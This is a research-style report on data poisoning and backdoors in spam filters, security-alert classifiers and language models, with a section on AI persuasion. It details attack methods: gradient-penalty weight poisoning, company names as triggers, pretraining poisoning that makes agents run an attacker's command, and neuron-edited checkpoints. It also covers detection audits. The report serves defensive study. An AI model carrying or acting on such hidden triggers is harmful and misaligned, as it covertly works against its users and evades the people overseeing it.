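Nelson and colleagues also tried adjusting the two cut-offs to fit the data. This kept genuine email out of the spam class during dictionary attacks, but the filter then marked almost all spam as unsure. Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks Against Naive Bayes*, instead let a similar filter learn more than one profile of spam. On the same email collection, almost all of the attack went into a second profile, leaving the original nearly unchanged. But the attack they describe lowers accuracy in general, so their method may not help a firm when an attack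 targets only its bid.

Several other filters use the same learning method, including the one in the Thunderbird email program. According to *Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on these attacks, the effect on each filter would depend on how much weight it gives the learned score when handling a message.

The attack on the bid is targeted poisoning. It only resembles a backdoor, because no single feature changes the classification. Each guessed word adds some evidence, which the filter weighs against the evidence from all the other words. The filter would still classify an email as genuine if the rival's name scored 0.96 but dozens of other words scored close to 0. In a backdoored neural network, one name can outweigh the rest of the text, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else the email will contain.

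### Backdoors that let bad messages through

Many organisations download a pre-trained model and fine-tune it on their own email. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, asked whether a backdoor in the downloaded model would survive this. Fine-tuning could erase it, since the victim's training takes no account of what the attacker wanted. They therefore trained the backdoored model to minimise

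$$L_P(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\,-\nabla L_P(\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla L_{FT}(\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the second term. The loss $L_P$ is low when the backdoor works, and $L_{FT}$ is the loss that the victim will later minimise. Each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction in which its loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, and a step that improves the filter for the victim weakens the backdoor. The second term penalises parameters for which this happens.

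They also replaced the embeddings of the trigger words, which were rare strings of letters, with the average embedding of words typical of the class the attacker wanted. Because the triggers seldom occur in the victim's data, fine-tuning hardly changes their embeddings.

Kurita and colleagues tested this on BERT, a language model often used for classification, with emails from Enron. They put 30 trigger words into each spam email and counted how many of these emails the filter then accepted. The spam emails averaged 328 words. F1, the score in the last column, is 100 when the filter sorts every ordinary email correctly.

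| Model | Spam with triggers that the filter accepted | F1 on email without triggers |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 0.4% | 99.0 |
| Simple training on poisoned examples | 97.1% | 41.0 |
| With the gradient penalty | 0.4% | 98.8 |
| With the penalty and the replaced embeddings | 57.8% | 98.8 |

The simple method's 97.1% is misleading because a model that called almost every email genuine would get similar figures, and nobody would keep using it. The full method left the filter's ordinary performance almost intact but got only 57.8% of the spam through. On film reviews, it changed negative ratings to positive every time. Kurita and colleagues suggest that spam is harder to disguise because it contains clear signs, including repeated mentions of drugs and get-rich-quick schemes.

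For these results, the attacker had the same emails that the victim used for fine-tuning. When the attacker had to use a different spam collection, 60.5% of the spam got through, but F1 fell to 68.8, which a victim would probably notice.

Roychoudhury and Veldanda, in *Application of BadNets in Spam Filters*, achieved far higher rates by giving the attacker control of the final model, so that no later fine-tuning could weaken the backdoor. They focused on small businesses that buy a filter or its training data, since large email providers train their own. Their filter was a recurrent network, an older type of neural network for text. They added the trigger to 10% of the spam in the training data and labelled those emails as genuine.

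The backdoored filters accepted 100% of the spam containing one trigger and 99.4% of the spam containing the other. Filters without a backdoor accepted 12% and 25% of the same emails, compared with about 6% and 9% of ordinary spam. The triggers were harmless sentences, so they presumably made the spam look a little more genuine even without a backdoor. Accuracy on emails without a trigger was 97.9% with either backdoor and slightly lower without one.

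This backdoor would not cause anyone to lose genuine email. Roychoudhury and Veldanda also added the triggers to genuine emails, and the filters accepted at least 99.9% of them. A genuine email that happened to contain a trigger would have been more likely than usual to reach the inbox.

*On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) tested larger and more recent models, although they sorted security alerts instead of email. The paper imagines a security team that replaces its model with someone else's fine-tuned version because it scores better on a benchmark. Karlsen and Eilertsen fine-tuned Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, and Qwen3, with 4 billion, to label alerts as malicious or harmless. They started with 1,000 synthetic alerts and added 100 malicious ones about a single user, which they labelled harmless. They then tested the models on other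 malicious alerts about that user.

| Model | Llama, overall accuracy | Llama, true alerts about the user dismissed | Qwen, overall accuracy | Qwen, true alerts about the user dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% | 17.3% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned on clean data | 96% | 20% | 86% | 71% |
| Fine-tuned on poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% | 82.7% | 100% |

Both poisoned models dismissed every true alert about the user, but this is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems. The clean Qwen model already dismissed 71% of these alerts. Also, 85% of the original 1,000 alerts were harmless, so a model that dismissed every alert would be about 85% accurate, slightly better than either poisoned model. Karlsen and Eilertsen don't report how many malicious alerts about *other* users the poisoned models caught, so their results don't rule out that the models simply learned to dismiss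 almost everything.

The design is still relevant to genuine email because the attacker doesn't have to insert the trigger. The trigger is the user's name, which the monitoring system itself writes in the alert. However, the error is again a false negative, so an intruder using that person's account would go unnoticed, but no wanted message would disappear.

Researchers could use existing methods to measure the opposite error, in which a filter marks genuine email as spam. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021), which also covers spam detection, defines success as the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class. If the chosen class is "spam", the same formula gives the share of genuine email lost.

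### Harmless messages that name a brand

The closest test of this reverse direction used text messages. In *SpamDam*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a BERT filter on spam that people had complained about on Twitter and Weibo. Anyone can post such a complaint, so an attacker could add false ones. The researchers tested whether false complaints could make the filter block harmless messages that mention a well-known brand, which they called a "reverse backdoor attack".

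The researchers took tweets that the clean filter had accepted, inserted a brand name at a random place in each, and added some of them to the training data as spam. They tested the resulting filter on another 1,000 such tweets. When the mislabelled tweets equalled 1% of the spam, the filter flagged up to 54% of the test messages. When they exceeded 15%, it flagged nearly all of the test messages.

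Poisoning 1% of the spam lowered the filter's overall accuracy by 1.58 percentage points, from 98.91%, and Li, Zhang and colleagues call the attack stealthy because the drop was so small. But the error rate more than doubled, from about 1.1% to 2.7%, so an operator who kept good records might well notice. The operator could not identify the target from the drop, though, because the same amount of mislabelled tweets without any brand name lowered accuracy by almost as much (1.4 points).

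In another version, they inserted the brand name into real spam. This also had a high success rate when they poisoned 5% of the spam or less, and a human reviewer would find it harder to catch because every label is correct. Fraudsters who pose as a bank already send similar messages, so an investigator who found many of them in the training data could not easily tell whether the sender meant to poison the filter or only to defraud the bank's customers.

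The 54% figure doesn't measure how much of a brand's real correspondence the filter would block, because the test messages were unrelated tweets with a name inserted. A real message from a bank looks more like the spam that imitates the bank than those tweets do, so the filter could be more likely to block it. But if the training data included the bank's real messages with the correct label, the filter would learn to accept them.

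Email also differs from text messages. When the researchers ran a set of emails through a filter trained only on text messages, just 55% of the emails it marked as spam were spam.

*Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that an attacker could also make a safety classifier, which screens requests to an AI system, block harmless requests with a chosen feature, such as a subject or a company's name.

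### Triggers in email the attacker does not write

To block someone else's email, an attacker needs a trigger that the email already contains. Securelist, the research site of the security company Kaspersky, discusses an attack on Kaspersky's own quarantine filter in which the attacker wants all email from his employer's rival to be quarantined.

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) describes the general form of such an attack, in which the attacker makes a classifier fail on one natural group of inputs while it still works on the rest, without altering any input once the model is in use. The paper uses "backdoor" only for attacks that add a pattern to the input. But a filter that drops every email naming a certain firm fits both descriptions if the firm's name counts as the trigger.

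Their experiments show that such a group can be small. In one image test, 126 poisoned examples caused the model to misclassify 74% of the pictures in the chosen group, while its accuracy on other pictures stayed close to normal. They also attacked a model that classifies film reviews, but they did not test an email filter.

Kurita and colleagues point out that using an everyday word as the trigger would set off the backdoor in unrelated texts, making the attack easy to detect. *Backdoor Attacks on Dense Retrieval via Public and Unintentional Triggers* (2024), a paper on search systems, makes the same point about triggers that users type by accident. But a trigger that is too rare would block hardly any email.

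A company name could meet both conditions. Kurita and colleagues used the names of five technology companies as triggers in film reviews, and the backdoored model rated every negative review that contained them as positive. It classified 92% of clean reviews correctly. They conclude that an attacker could link any noun to any class.

That conclusion may not hold for the name of a firm that regularly writes to the organisation under attack. Film reviews rarely mention technology companies, so fine-tuning on them gave the model few examples that could change what it had learned about those names. The organisation's training data would include the firm's real emails, labelled as genuine, and each of them would weaken the backdoor. Similarly, under the SpamBayes formula, the attack raised the score of a name found in 200 genuine emails much less than that of a name found in 10. A firm that seldom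 writes to the organisation has less protection.

Blocking email is easier than getting spam accepted in one respect. An attacker who can only send email to the victim, or report messages as spam, can only add training examples labelled as spam, and those are what he needs to make the filter block email containing a particular name. The obvious way to get spam accepted is to add examples labelled as genuine, and Roychoudhury and Veldanda assumed that the attacker could change the labels himself. Huang and colleagues got harmful requests past a safety classifier without such examples, but they describe this as particularly challenging.

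If the firm's name were the trigger, the filter would also lose emails that the firm did not send, such as a customer's question to a colleague about the firm, a supplier's invoice that mentions it, or a reply that quotes the firm's original email. These additional losses would make the attack more harmful, but more people might notice and complain.

The attacker could use a topic instead of a name. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write negatively about a famous person whenever a question was about them, without any special marker in the question. For a filter, the topic might be a strike or a medical condition. The attacker would have less control over which emails such a trigger affected, since people can discuss a subject in many ways.

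A style of writing can also be a trigger. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025) describes backdoors in text classifiers that respond to a single feature of style, such as informal language with internet slang. The paper on search systems used grammatical errors as triggers. None of these experiments tested a dialect as a trigger in an email filter, but the results make it plausible that one would work. Such a filter would reject email because of how it was written, regardless of sender or subject. If the trigger were a common error, the filter could also reject email from people writing in a second language.

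### How little the loss changes the totals

Suppose an organisation receives 10,000 genuine emails a day, and 20 of them name a particular firm. A backdoored filter drops 19 of the 20. The attack success rate is 95%, but the false positive rate rises by only 0.19 percentage points.

If the filter already stops 1% of genuine email by mistake, it loses about 100 emails a day without any attack. Chance alone would typically move that number up or down by about 10, because $\sqrt{10{,}000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 10$. An increase of 19 on a single day would be unusual but not alarming. Over 30 days the backdoor would add 570 lost emails, while chance would typically move the total by only about 55, so the increase would be clear to anyone with a complete count of lost emails. However, an operator usually learns of a lost email only when someone looks for it or complains, and the normal error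 rate also changes as people's correspondence changes.

Testing the filter before it goes into use could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 1,000 genuine emails would include about two that name the firm, and has a 13.5% chance of including none. If the filter stopped both, the tester would see them among about a dozen errors, and would have to notice that both named the same firm and suspect that this was more than a coincidence.

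Counting errors separately for each firm would reveal the pattern much sooner. At a 1% error rate, the expected loss is 0.2 emails out of 20, far fewer than 19. The operator would still have to rule out an ordinary fault, since a filter can start losing one sender's email without any attack. Firms that send little email are the easiest to miss in such a count, and they also have the fewest genuine messages in the training data to counter the attack.

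Kurita and colleagues suggest a more direct check. The defender inserts each word in the vocabulary into a set of sample texts, one word at a time, and records how often the classification changes. A rare word that changes the classification very often is suspicious. The triggers stood out clearly in their models for classifying film reviews and detecting offensive language, but less clearly in the spam filter, where the backdoor was weaker.

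Researchers looked for words that made the filter accept spam. To find a backdoor that blocks genuine email, a defender would instead insert names into genuine emails and see which ones made the filter reject them. This would take many runs, and inserting single words would not reveal a trigger that was a topic or a dialect. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines another way to audit a filter, which uses the reasons a language model gives for its classifications.

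## Tests of how a backdoor gets into a model and whether it can be found

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the attacker access to the training data or the whole model. Outside a laboratory, an attacker would have to get poisoned text into data that a developer collects, or tamper with a model before someone else deploys it. The public web is an obvious place to start, because anyone can publish there and developers take much of their pre-training text from it.

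### Poisoned documents on the web

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attacker can backdoor a model with a fixed number of documents, however large its training data. Researchers used to assume that the attacker must control a fixed share of the data, which would protect large models because even 0.1% of a huge collection is a huge number of documents. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data to teach each model to write gibberish after a trigger.

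The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for a model with 13 billion parameters. The attack failed when the researchers used only 100 documents. They measured the effect by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the output. A rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text, and the successful attacks raised perplexity by more than 200.

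The researchers also taught an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened this backdoor, and the speed depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned examples.

Both behaviours are very different from disinformation. A reader who gets gibberish or unexpected German knows that something is wrong, and the model doesn't have to state anything false. 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model a simple reaction, but teaching it to tell a plausible lie about a chosen subject might take many more.

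Poisoned documents also have to reach the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance of this for text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers draw on, and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of these pages, they replaced the comments with their own text. Of the replacements, 71.9% survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those then passed one developer's filters for language and quality. The chance that a comment on a randomly chosen page reaches the training data is therefore

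$$0.034\times 0.719\times 0.055\approx 0.0013$$

or 0.13%. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the data would have to try about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated posting. They posted nothing on live websites, however, so the estimate leaves out moderators and spam protection that might stop the comments. Other developers' filters could also give a different result.

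The same researchers then ran a test much closer to a slanted reply, training models on text that favoured one company over a competitor. They used pairs of carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and vaccine makers, and checked which company's praise the model gave a higher probability. They added no trigger, but the companies' names work much like one because the preference can only show when a question mentions them. When 0.1% of the training text was poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters gave praise of the favoured company a higher probability 71.5% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model.

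Most of this preference disappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the model on clean conversations to make it a chatbot. The gap shrank from 19 points to 2.6, which may be due to chance because the test had only 20 questions for each pair of companies. In a much smaller model, with 65 million parameters, the gap shrank from 18.6 points to 7.4.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. In a separate test of such rewriting, about two-thirds of the slanted claims kept their meaning, while the rewriting removed the poison meant to produce gibberish. Slanted claims may therefore reach the training data more easily but still have little effect on the finished chatbot.

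### A success rate counted over 32 attempts

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that lasted much better. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training text for models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer by issuing commands. The backdoor made the agent issue a command that downloads and runs the attacker's program.

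One of the two triggers was a rare string that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name, which a user could supply in an ordinary request. The file-path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned text. This matters for email because a name used as a trigger would appear in many different sentences.

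The paper reports that the attack succeeds on about 92% of requests to the largest model, counting a request as a success if any of 32 responses to it contained the command. The table compares this with the rate for a single response, after all the clean training.

| Parameters | File-path trigger, any of 32 responses | File-path trigger, single response | Rare-string trigger, any of 32 responses | Rare-string trigger, single response |
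|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Each figure averages three training runs, and the single-response rate for the largest model with the file-path trigger ranged from 37.2% to 61.8% across them. The backdoor must also have worked far better on some requests than on others. If every response had an independent 50.9% chance of containing the command, all 32 responses to a request would lack it about once in eight billion requests ($0.491^{32}$), but this happened on 7.3% of requests.

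Hu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it works in at least one of 32 responses, because an agent encounters the trigger many times and a single malicious command can be enough to take over a computer. The single-response rate is a better measure of the risk for a chatbot user who reads one answer, or for a filter that classifies each email once.

The three stages of clean training barely weakened the backdoor. On the largest model, the rate over 32 responses was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The poisoned models scored as well as clean ones on general tests (58.5% and 58.3% at the largest size) and almost never issued the command without the trigger.

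Larger models were therefore more vulnerable to this attack, whereas in Graf and colleagues' study larger models lost more of their slant during clean training. The two studies differ in many ways, so model size may not explain the contrast. One difference is that a fixed command is a single string to memorise, while a preference has to show up in answers to many different questions. Hu and colleagues say it remains open whether behaviour that a model can't reduce to a memorised string would last as well.

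Their attack also took far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% was roughly 500,000 documents, and an attacker would have to post comments on about 380 million pages to get that many into the data, at the rate Graf and colleagues estimated. With 2,500 documents and the rare-string trigger, the largest model issued the command on only 1.4% of requests, even with 32 attempts at each. The near-constant number of documents that Souly and colleagues found for gibberish does not seem to hold for all backdoors.

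### Fine-tuning data and altered checkpoints

Developers often select their fine-tuning data themselves or pay contractors to write it, so an attacker would need access to one of these sources. Souly and colleagues note that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied poisoning the web. In fine-tuning experiments, Souly's team taught the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

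A developer who tests a supplier's data may still miss the poison in it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoned data that has little effect until a developer adds clean data to it. In the main experiment, a language model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for requests that contained a certain first name. The lists contained no German. The researchers fine-tuned another copy of the model on these lists alone, and it never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists, from requests without the name, the resulting model answered in German 72% of the time if a question contained the name, and never otherwise.

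They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose that a model can attribute the German to the task of listing numbers, with weight $w_{\text{task}}$, or to the name, with weight $w_{\text{name}}$. Every poisoned example contains both, so the poisoned data alone only requires that

$$w_{\text{task}}+w_{\text{name}}=1$$

A standard preference for small weights then puts most of the total weight on the task. The test questions contain the name but don't involve listing numbers, so the model answers in English. The clean examples contain the task without the name or the influence of German, which pushes $w_{\text{task}}$ towards 0. The whole effect then has to come from the weight on the name, so the name becomes a trigger.

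Clarke and colleagues found the same pattern in an image classifier, which is closer to an email filter than the unusual case of German number lists. They marked 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 with a white patch and labelled them all as 7. The classifier then mistook 9.8% of other marked digits for a 7. After the researchers added 9,000 correctly labelled pictures of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch, it mistook 60.5% of the other marked digits for a 7.

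This complicates the earlier point that a firm's own letters weaken a backdoor that uses its name. The letters should still weaken it, but genuine email from everyone else might strengthen it by teaching the filter that the name distinguishes the poisoned examples from the rest. Clarke and colleagues did not test email, but their results suggest that a developer who trains a test model on a purchased dataset alone can get a reassuring result even if the data would be dangerous in a larger mixture.

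An attacker can also tamper with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights. In November 2026, Microsoft published two accounts of such attacks on AI agents. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes a backdoor that researchers created without poisoned data, by directly editing fewer than ten of the model's neurons.

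According to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026), Microsoft had not seen attackers use the editing technique. Attackers would need permission to change the stored weights, which they could get through a compromised account or storage system. A company that trained its own model could therefore be a victim too.

The attacks on agents all target commands. Among the studies described here of how a backdoor gets into a model, only the one on company preferences planted something like a slanted reply, and its effect mostly disappeared in a finished chatbot. None of these studies tested whether a backdoor planted in web text could make an email filter drop genuine messages.

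### Backdoor complications

An attacker who publishes a backdoored model can't control what people build with it. In *The Ripple Effect*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when someone adapts such a model to a task the attacker did not plan for. They call the resulting side effects "backdoor complications", which can reveal the attack.

The researchers backdoored four pre-trained models, including BERT and GPT-2, so that they gave the attacker's label to any film review containing a politician's name. This worked almost every time. The researchers then acted as a user who downloads the model for another task, such as sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 subjects. They kept the downloaded weights fixed and trained only a new last layer.

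One of the BERT models put 6.09% of the entries under "animal" without the name, and 99.88% when the researchers replaced the first word of each entry with the name. Models that judged grammar, sorted news or classified texts by gender also tended to put texts with the name into one class.

To measure the change, Zhang and colleagues compared the shares of the classes with the trigger, $P$, and without it, $Q$:

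$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{x}P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

This is 0 when the trigger changes nothing. For the encyclopedia entries it was 2.79, nearly all of which came from the "animal" class ($0.9988\times\ln(0.9988/0.0609)\approx 2.79$).

A company that used a model like this to sort email might notice that every message containing a certain name got the same label. If the label were "phishing", people would lose genuine email even though the attacker had only meant to influence film reviews. None of the five datasets in the main experiments consisted of email, so it is unclear which label a filter would give these messages.

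Complications are an unreliable warning of a backdoor. They appear only when the input contains the trigger, so a company whose test emails never mention the politician would see nothing unusual. Fine-tuning all the weights instead of only the last layer might also weaken them. Zhang and colleagues found that an attacker can reduce complications without knowing what users will build, so a model that shows none may still have a backdoor.

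### Checking individual outputs

Some detectors examine each output while the model is in use. The audit in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* asks a classifier for a label and a short reason, then checks whether the reason matches the text. If a backdoored filter has called a clinic's letter phishing because of the clinic's name, it may give a reason that has little to do with the letter. The score is

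$$D=1-\max(G_{\text{words}},\,G_{\text{clause}})$$

where $G_{\text{words}}$ is the share of the reason's main words that also occur in the text, and $G_{\text{clause}}$ measures how closely the reason resembles the most similar clause. If one in five words matches and no clause is closer than that, $D$ is 0.8. The auditor runs the classifier on 256 clean examples and sets a cut-off for each label that about 5% of them would exceed.

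The researchers tried this on two models with 7 billion parameters, using five sets of texts and four kinds of backdoor. The audit wrongly flagged at most 3.7% of clean texts. In 39 of the 40 combinations, fewer than 10% of the texts with a trigger received the attacker's label and escaped the audit. In the remaining combination, which involved news topics, about half did. When the models screened comments for abuse, the task most like filtering email, that share was always below 2%.

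The audit did much worse when the attacker had also trained the model to give convincing reasons. Even an extended version, allowed to flag 10% of clean texts, missed 46% to 63% of the texts with a trigger. The paper recommends using the audit to send cases to a human reviewer, not to block anything automatically.

The false alarms would be a problem for email. In the earlier example, an organisation receives 10,000 genuine emails a day and loses 19 of them to a backdoor. A false alarm rate of 3% would add about 300 messages to review each day. The organisation could limit the work by auditing only messages that the filter had blocked. A false alarm would then take up a reviewer's time but would not delay any email that would otherwise have arrived.

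In *ConfGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe a backdoor detector for models that write text. They noticed that when a backdoored model produces the attacker's planted text, it gives each successive word an unusually high and steady probability, close to 1. Their detector looks for a run of such words as the model writes. In most of their tests, it caught nearly all the planted outputs and raised few false alarms. The method suits a fixed sentence or web address, but a slanted opinion varies from one question to the next, so it may not leave the same pattern.

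### Reviewing a model before use

Defenders can also examine the model itself, for example by comparing its weights with those of the original version. Pogorelec reports that ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas the backdoors that Microsoft's researchers implanted tend to make large changes in a few places. Reliable detection depends on having the original, and one of the researchers said that no scan could prove a model safe.

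Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, tested this kind of review on many models. Bulut imagines a team that trusts a base model and receives a fine-tuned version, or update, from a supplier. A script compares the two sets of weights and lists the tokens that the update affects most. For comparison, the script also uses clean updates, which the team has to make itself. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, reads the list and a description of what the update is supposed to do, and judges whether the update does anything else that matters for security.

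The updates were versions of a small model that writes code. The main backdoor made the code contact a different web address from the one the user had named. Astra flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (85%) and correctly described the change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%).

These rates apply to a narrow case. Bulut designed the list with this backdoor in mind. Astra flagged only 2 of 16 updates whose harmful behaviours had been proposed by another language model, and it found none of 48 backdoored adapters, the small add-ons that Dong and colleagues used to insert phishing links into answers. The main backdoor also replaces one particular word with another, which the list can show clearly, whereas a model that speaks badly of a politician may not have any single word that stands out.

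A second test, which involved running the models, worked better. A script gave both versions the same six tasks with their correct answers and recorded which words the update had made more likely. Astra used this record to flag 46 of the 47 backdoored updates, 41 of the 48 adapters, and 1 of 160 clean updates. It didn't need to know the trigger, presumably because the backdoor had slightly changed the model's probabilities even when the trigger was absent.

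### What a flag means when backdoors are rare

Bulut's test set contained far more backdoored models than a company is likely to receive. Suppose instead that one update in 1,000 has a backdoor. This is only an assumption, since the studies described here do not measure the real rate. Of a million updates, 1,000 are then backdoored and the review flags about 851 of them. It also flags about 21,850 of the 999,000 clean ones. The probability that a flagged update really has a backdoor is

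$$\frac{0.001\times\frac{40}{47}}{0.001\times\frac{40}{47}+0.999\times\frac{7}{320}}\approx 0.037$$

or 3.7%. More than 96 of every 100 flags are false alarms, even though the review catches 85% of the backdoors and wrongly flags only 2.2% of clean updates.

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common backdoors are. If one update in 100 had a backdoor, about 28% of flags would be correct. The share also depends on the false alarm rate, which 320 updates are too few to measure precisely. Bulut gives 4.07% as an upper bound. If the rate were that high and one update in 1,000 had a backdoor, only about 2% of flags would be correct. With the rates from the second test, in which the script ran the models, about 14% would be correct, but that estimate relies on a single false alarm among 160 updates.

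A company that rejected a supplier after one flag would therefore usually be wrong. Repeating the same review may not help much. Astra flagged seven clean updates in the main test, and it flagged five of them again when given a different description of their purpose. A different kind of check, or a close look at the change Astra describes, would be more useful.

An update that passes the review has about a 1 in 6,600 chance of containing a backdoor, compared with 1 in 1,000 before the review. The review misses 149 of the 1,000 backdoored updates and passes about 977,000 clean ones. This estimate holds only for backdoors as easy to find as the one in the test.

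### What a small firm can check

A small firm usually buys email filtering as a service. It can see which messages arrive and which are quarantined, but it can't use most methods for finding a backdoor because it doesn't have the model's weights or training data.

| Check | What it needs | Would a firm that buys a filtering service have it? |
|---|---|---|
| RONI, which tests whether a training email does harm | The training data and the ability to retrain the filter | No |
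| Comparison with the original weights | Both sets of weights | No |
| Review of the weights, as tested by Bulut | Both sets of weights and clean updates for comparison | No |
| Comparison of outputs, as tested by Bulut | Both models and the probabilities they give to words | No |
| *ConfGuard* | The probability of each word in a written answer | No, and a filter may return only a label |
| The audit in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* | A label and a reason from the same model, and clean examples | Only if the service provides them |
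| Inserting names into test messages | The filter's decisions and a list of names | Yes |

Filtering services increasingly give reasons for their decisions. Microsoft, for example, plans to have a language model explain its verdicts. But the audit depends on the same model choosing the label and giving the reason. If one model blocks an email and another explains the decision afterwards, the explanation may fit the email well without revealing why the first model blocked it.

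A firm that downloads a model and runs its own filter is better placed to check for a backdoor, because it has the weights. It still needs the original version to compare them with, and someone who can make the comparison. It could ask the supplier to name the base model and say where to get an untouched copy.

Any customer can run a simple version of the insertion tests that Kurita and colleagues proposed for classifiers and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed for spun models. A firm could send itself pairs of harmless emails, identical except that one mentions a supplier or client. Both emails should come from the same outside account, because filters also judge the sender. If the filter repeatedly blocks only the emails that mention a particular client, the firm has found a problem worth reporting, whether the cause is a backdoor or an ordinary fault. The test can't find a trigger that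 the firm doesn't think to try, but the firm knows who normally writes to it and can try those names first.

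## Experiments on people who read slanted or false AI replies

A backdoor that slants every answer a chatbot gives about a topic would do little harm if readers ignored the slant. The laboratory studies of backdoors measured only what the models wrote, so evidence about readers has to come from other research. Political scientists and psychologists have instructed models without backdoors to argue for a position, then measured people's opinions afterwards. Readers see only the text, so a slanted answer should have much the same effect whether it comes from an instruction or a backdoor.

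### Conversations meant to persuade

The largest of these experiments is reported in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in Science in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 UK adults talk with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, and the model then tried to move them towards a set position. Those who talked with GPT-4o moved about 9 points more than people who had no persuasive conversation. A month later, 36% to 42% of this effect remained.

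People who only read a 200-word message from the same model moved 6.1 points. This figure is more useful for judging a backdoor, since many users would read one slanted answer and leave. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) also found, in experiments with 4,829 people, that reading was enough to change attitudes. It is less certain how much a conversation adds. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

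The models in the Science study were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. The instruction to concentrate on facts also made some models less accurate. One version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time under this instruction and 78% under the others. David Rand, one of the researchers, suggested in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that a model that has to produce many facts eventually runs out of good ones.

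When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims but was no more persuasive. An attacker who only wants to change opinions may therefore have little reason to plant falsehoods. A one-sided choice of true facts might persuade people just as well, and fact-checking would not catch it.

They also tried to make models more persuasive through training. Fine-tuning on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, which is roughly what a poisoner could imitate, brought no significant gain. A second method made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, but it used another model to choose the best of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. Someone who had only poisoned the training data could not add that step.

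Opinions about candidates moved less. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment in Nature in which Lin and colleagues had more than 2,300 Americans talk with a model that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the model's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and about a third of the effect remained after a month. Science News reports that people in Canada and Poland moved roughly 10 points towards a candidate they had not favoured, but the American conversations seldom changed how anyone planned to vote. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), but the reader of a backdoored reply would not.

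Models can also influence what people do. The study *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* compared models with ordinary people and champion debaters. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes the study's finding that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for a children's charity.

### Slants that people didn't notice

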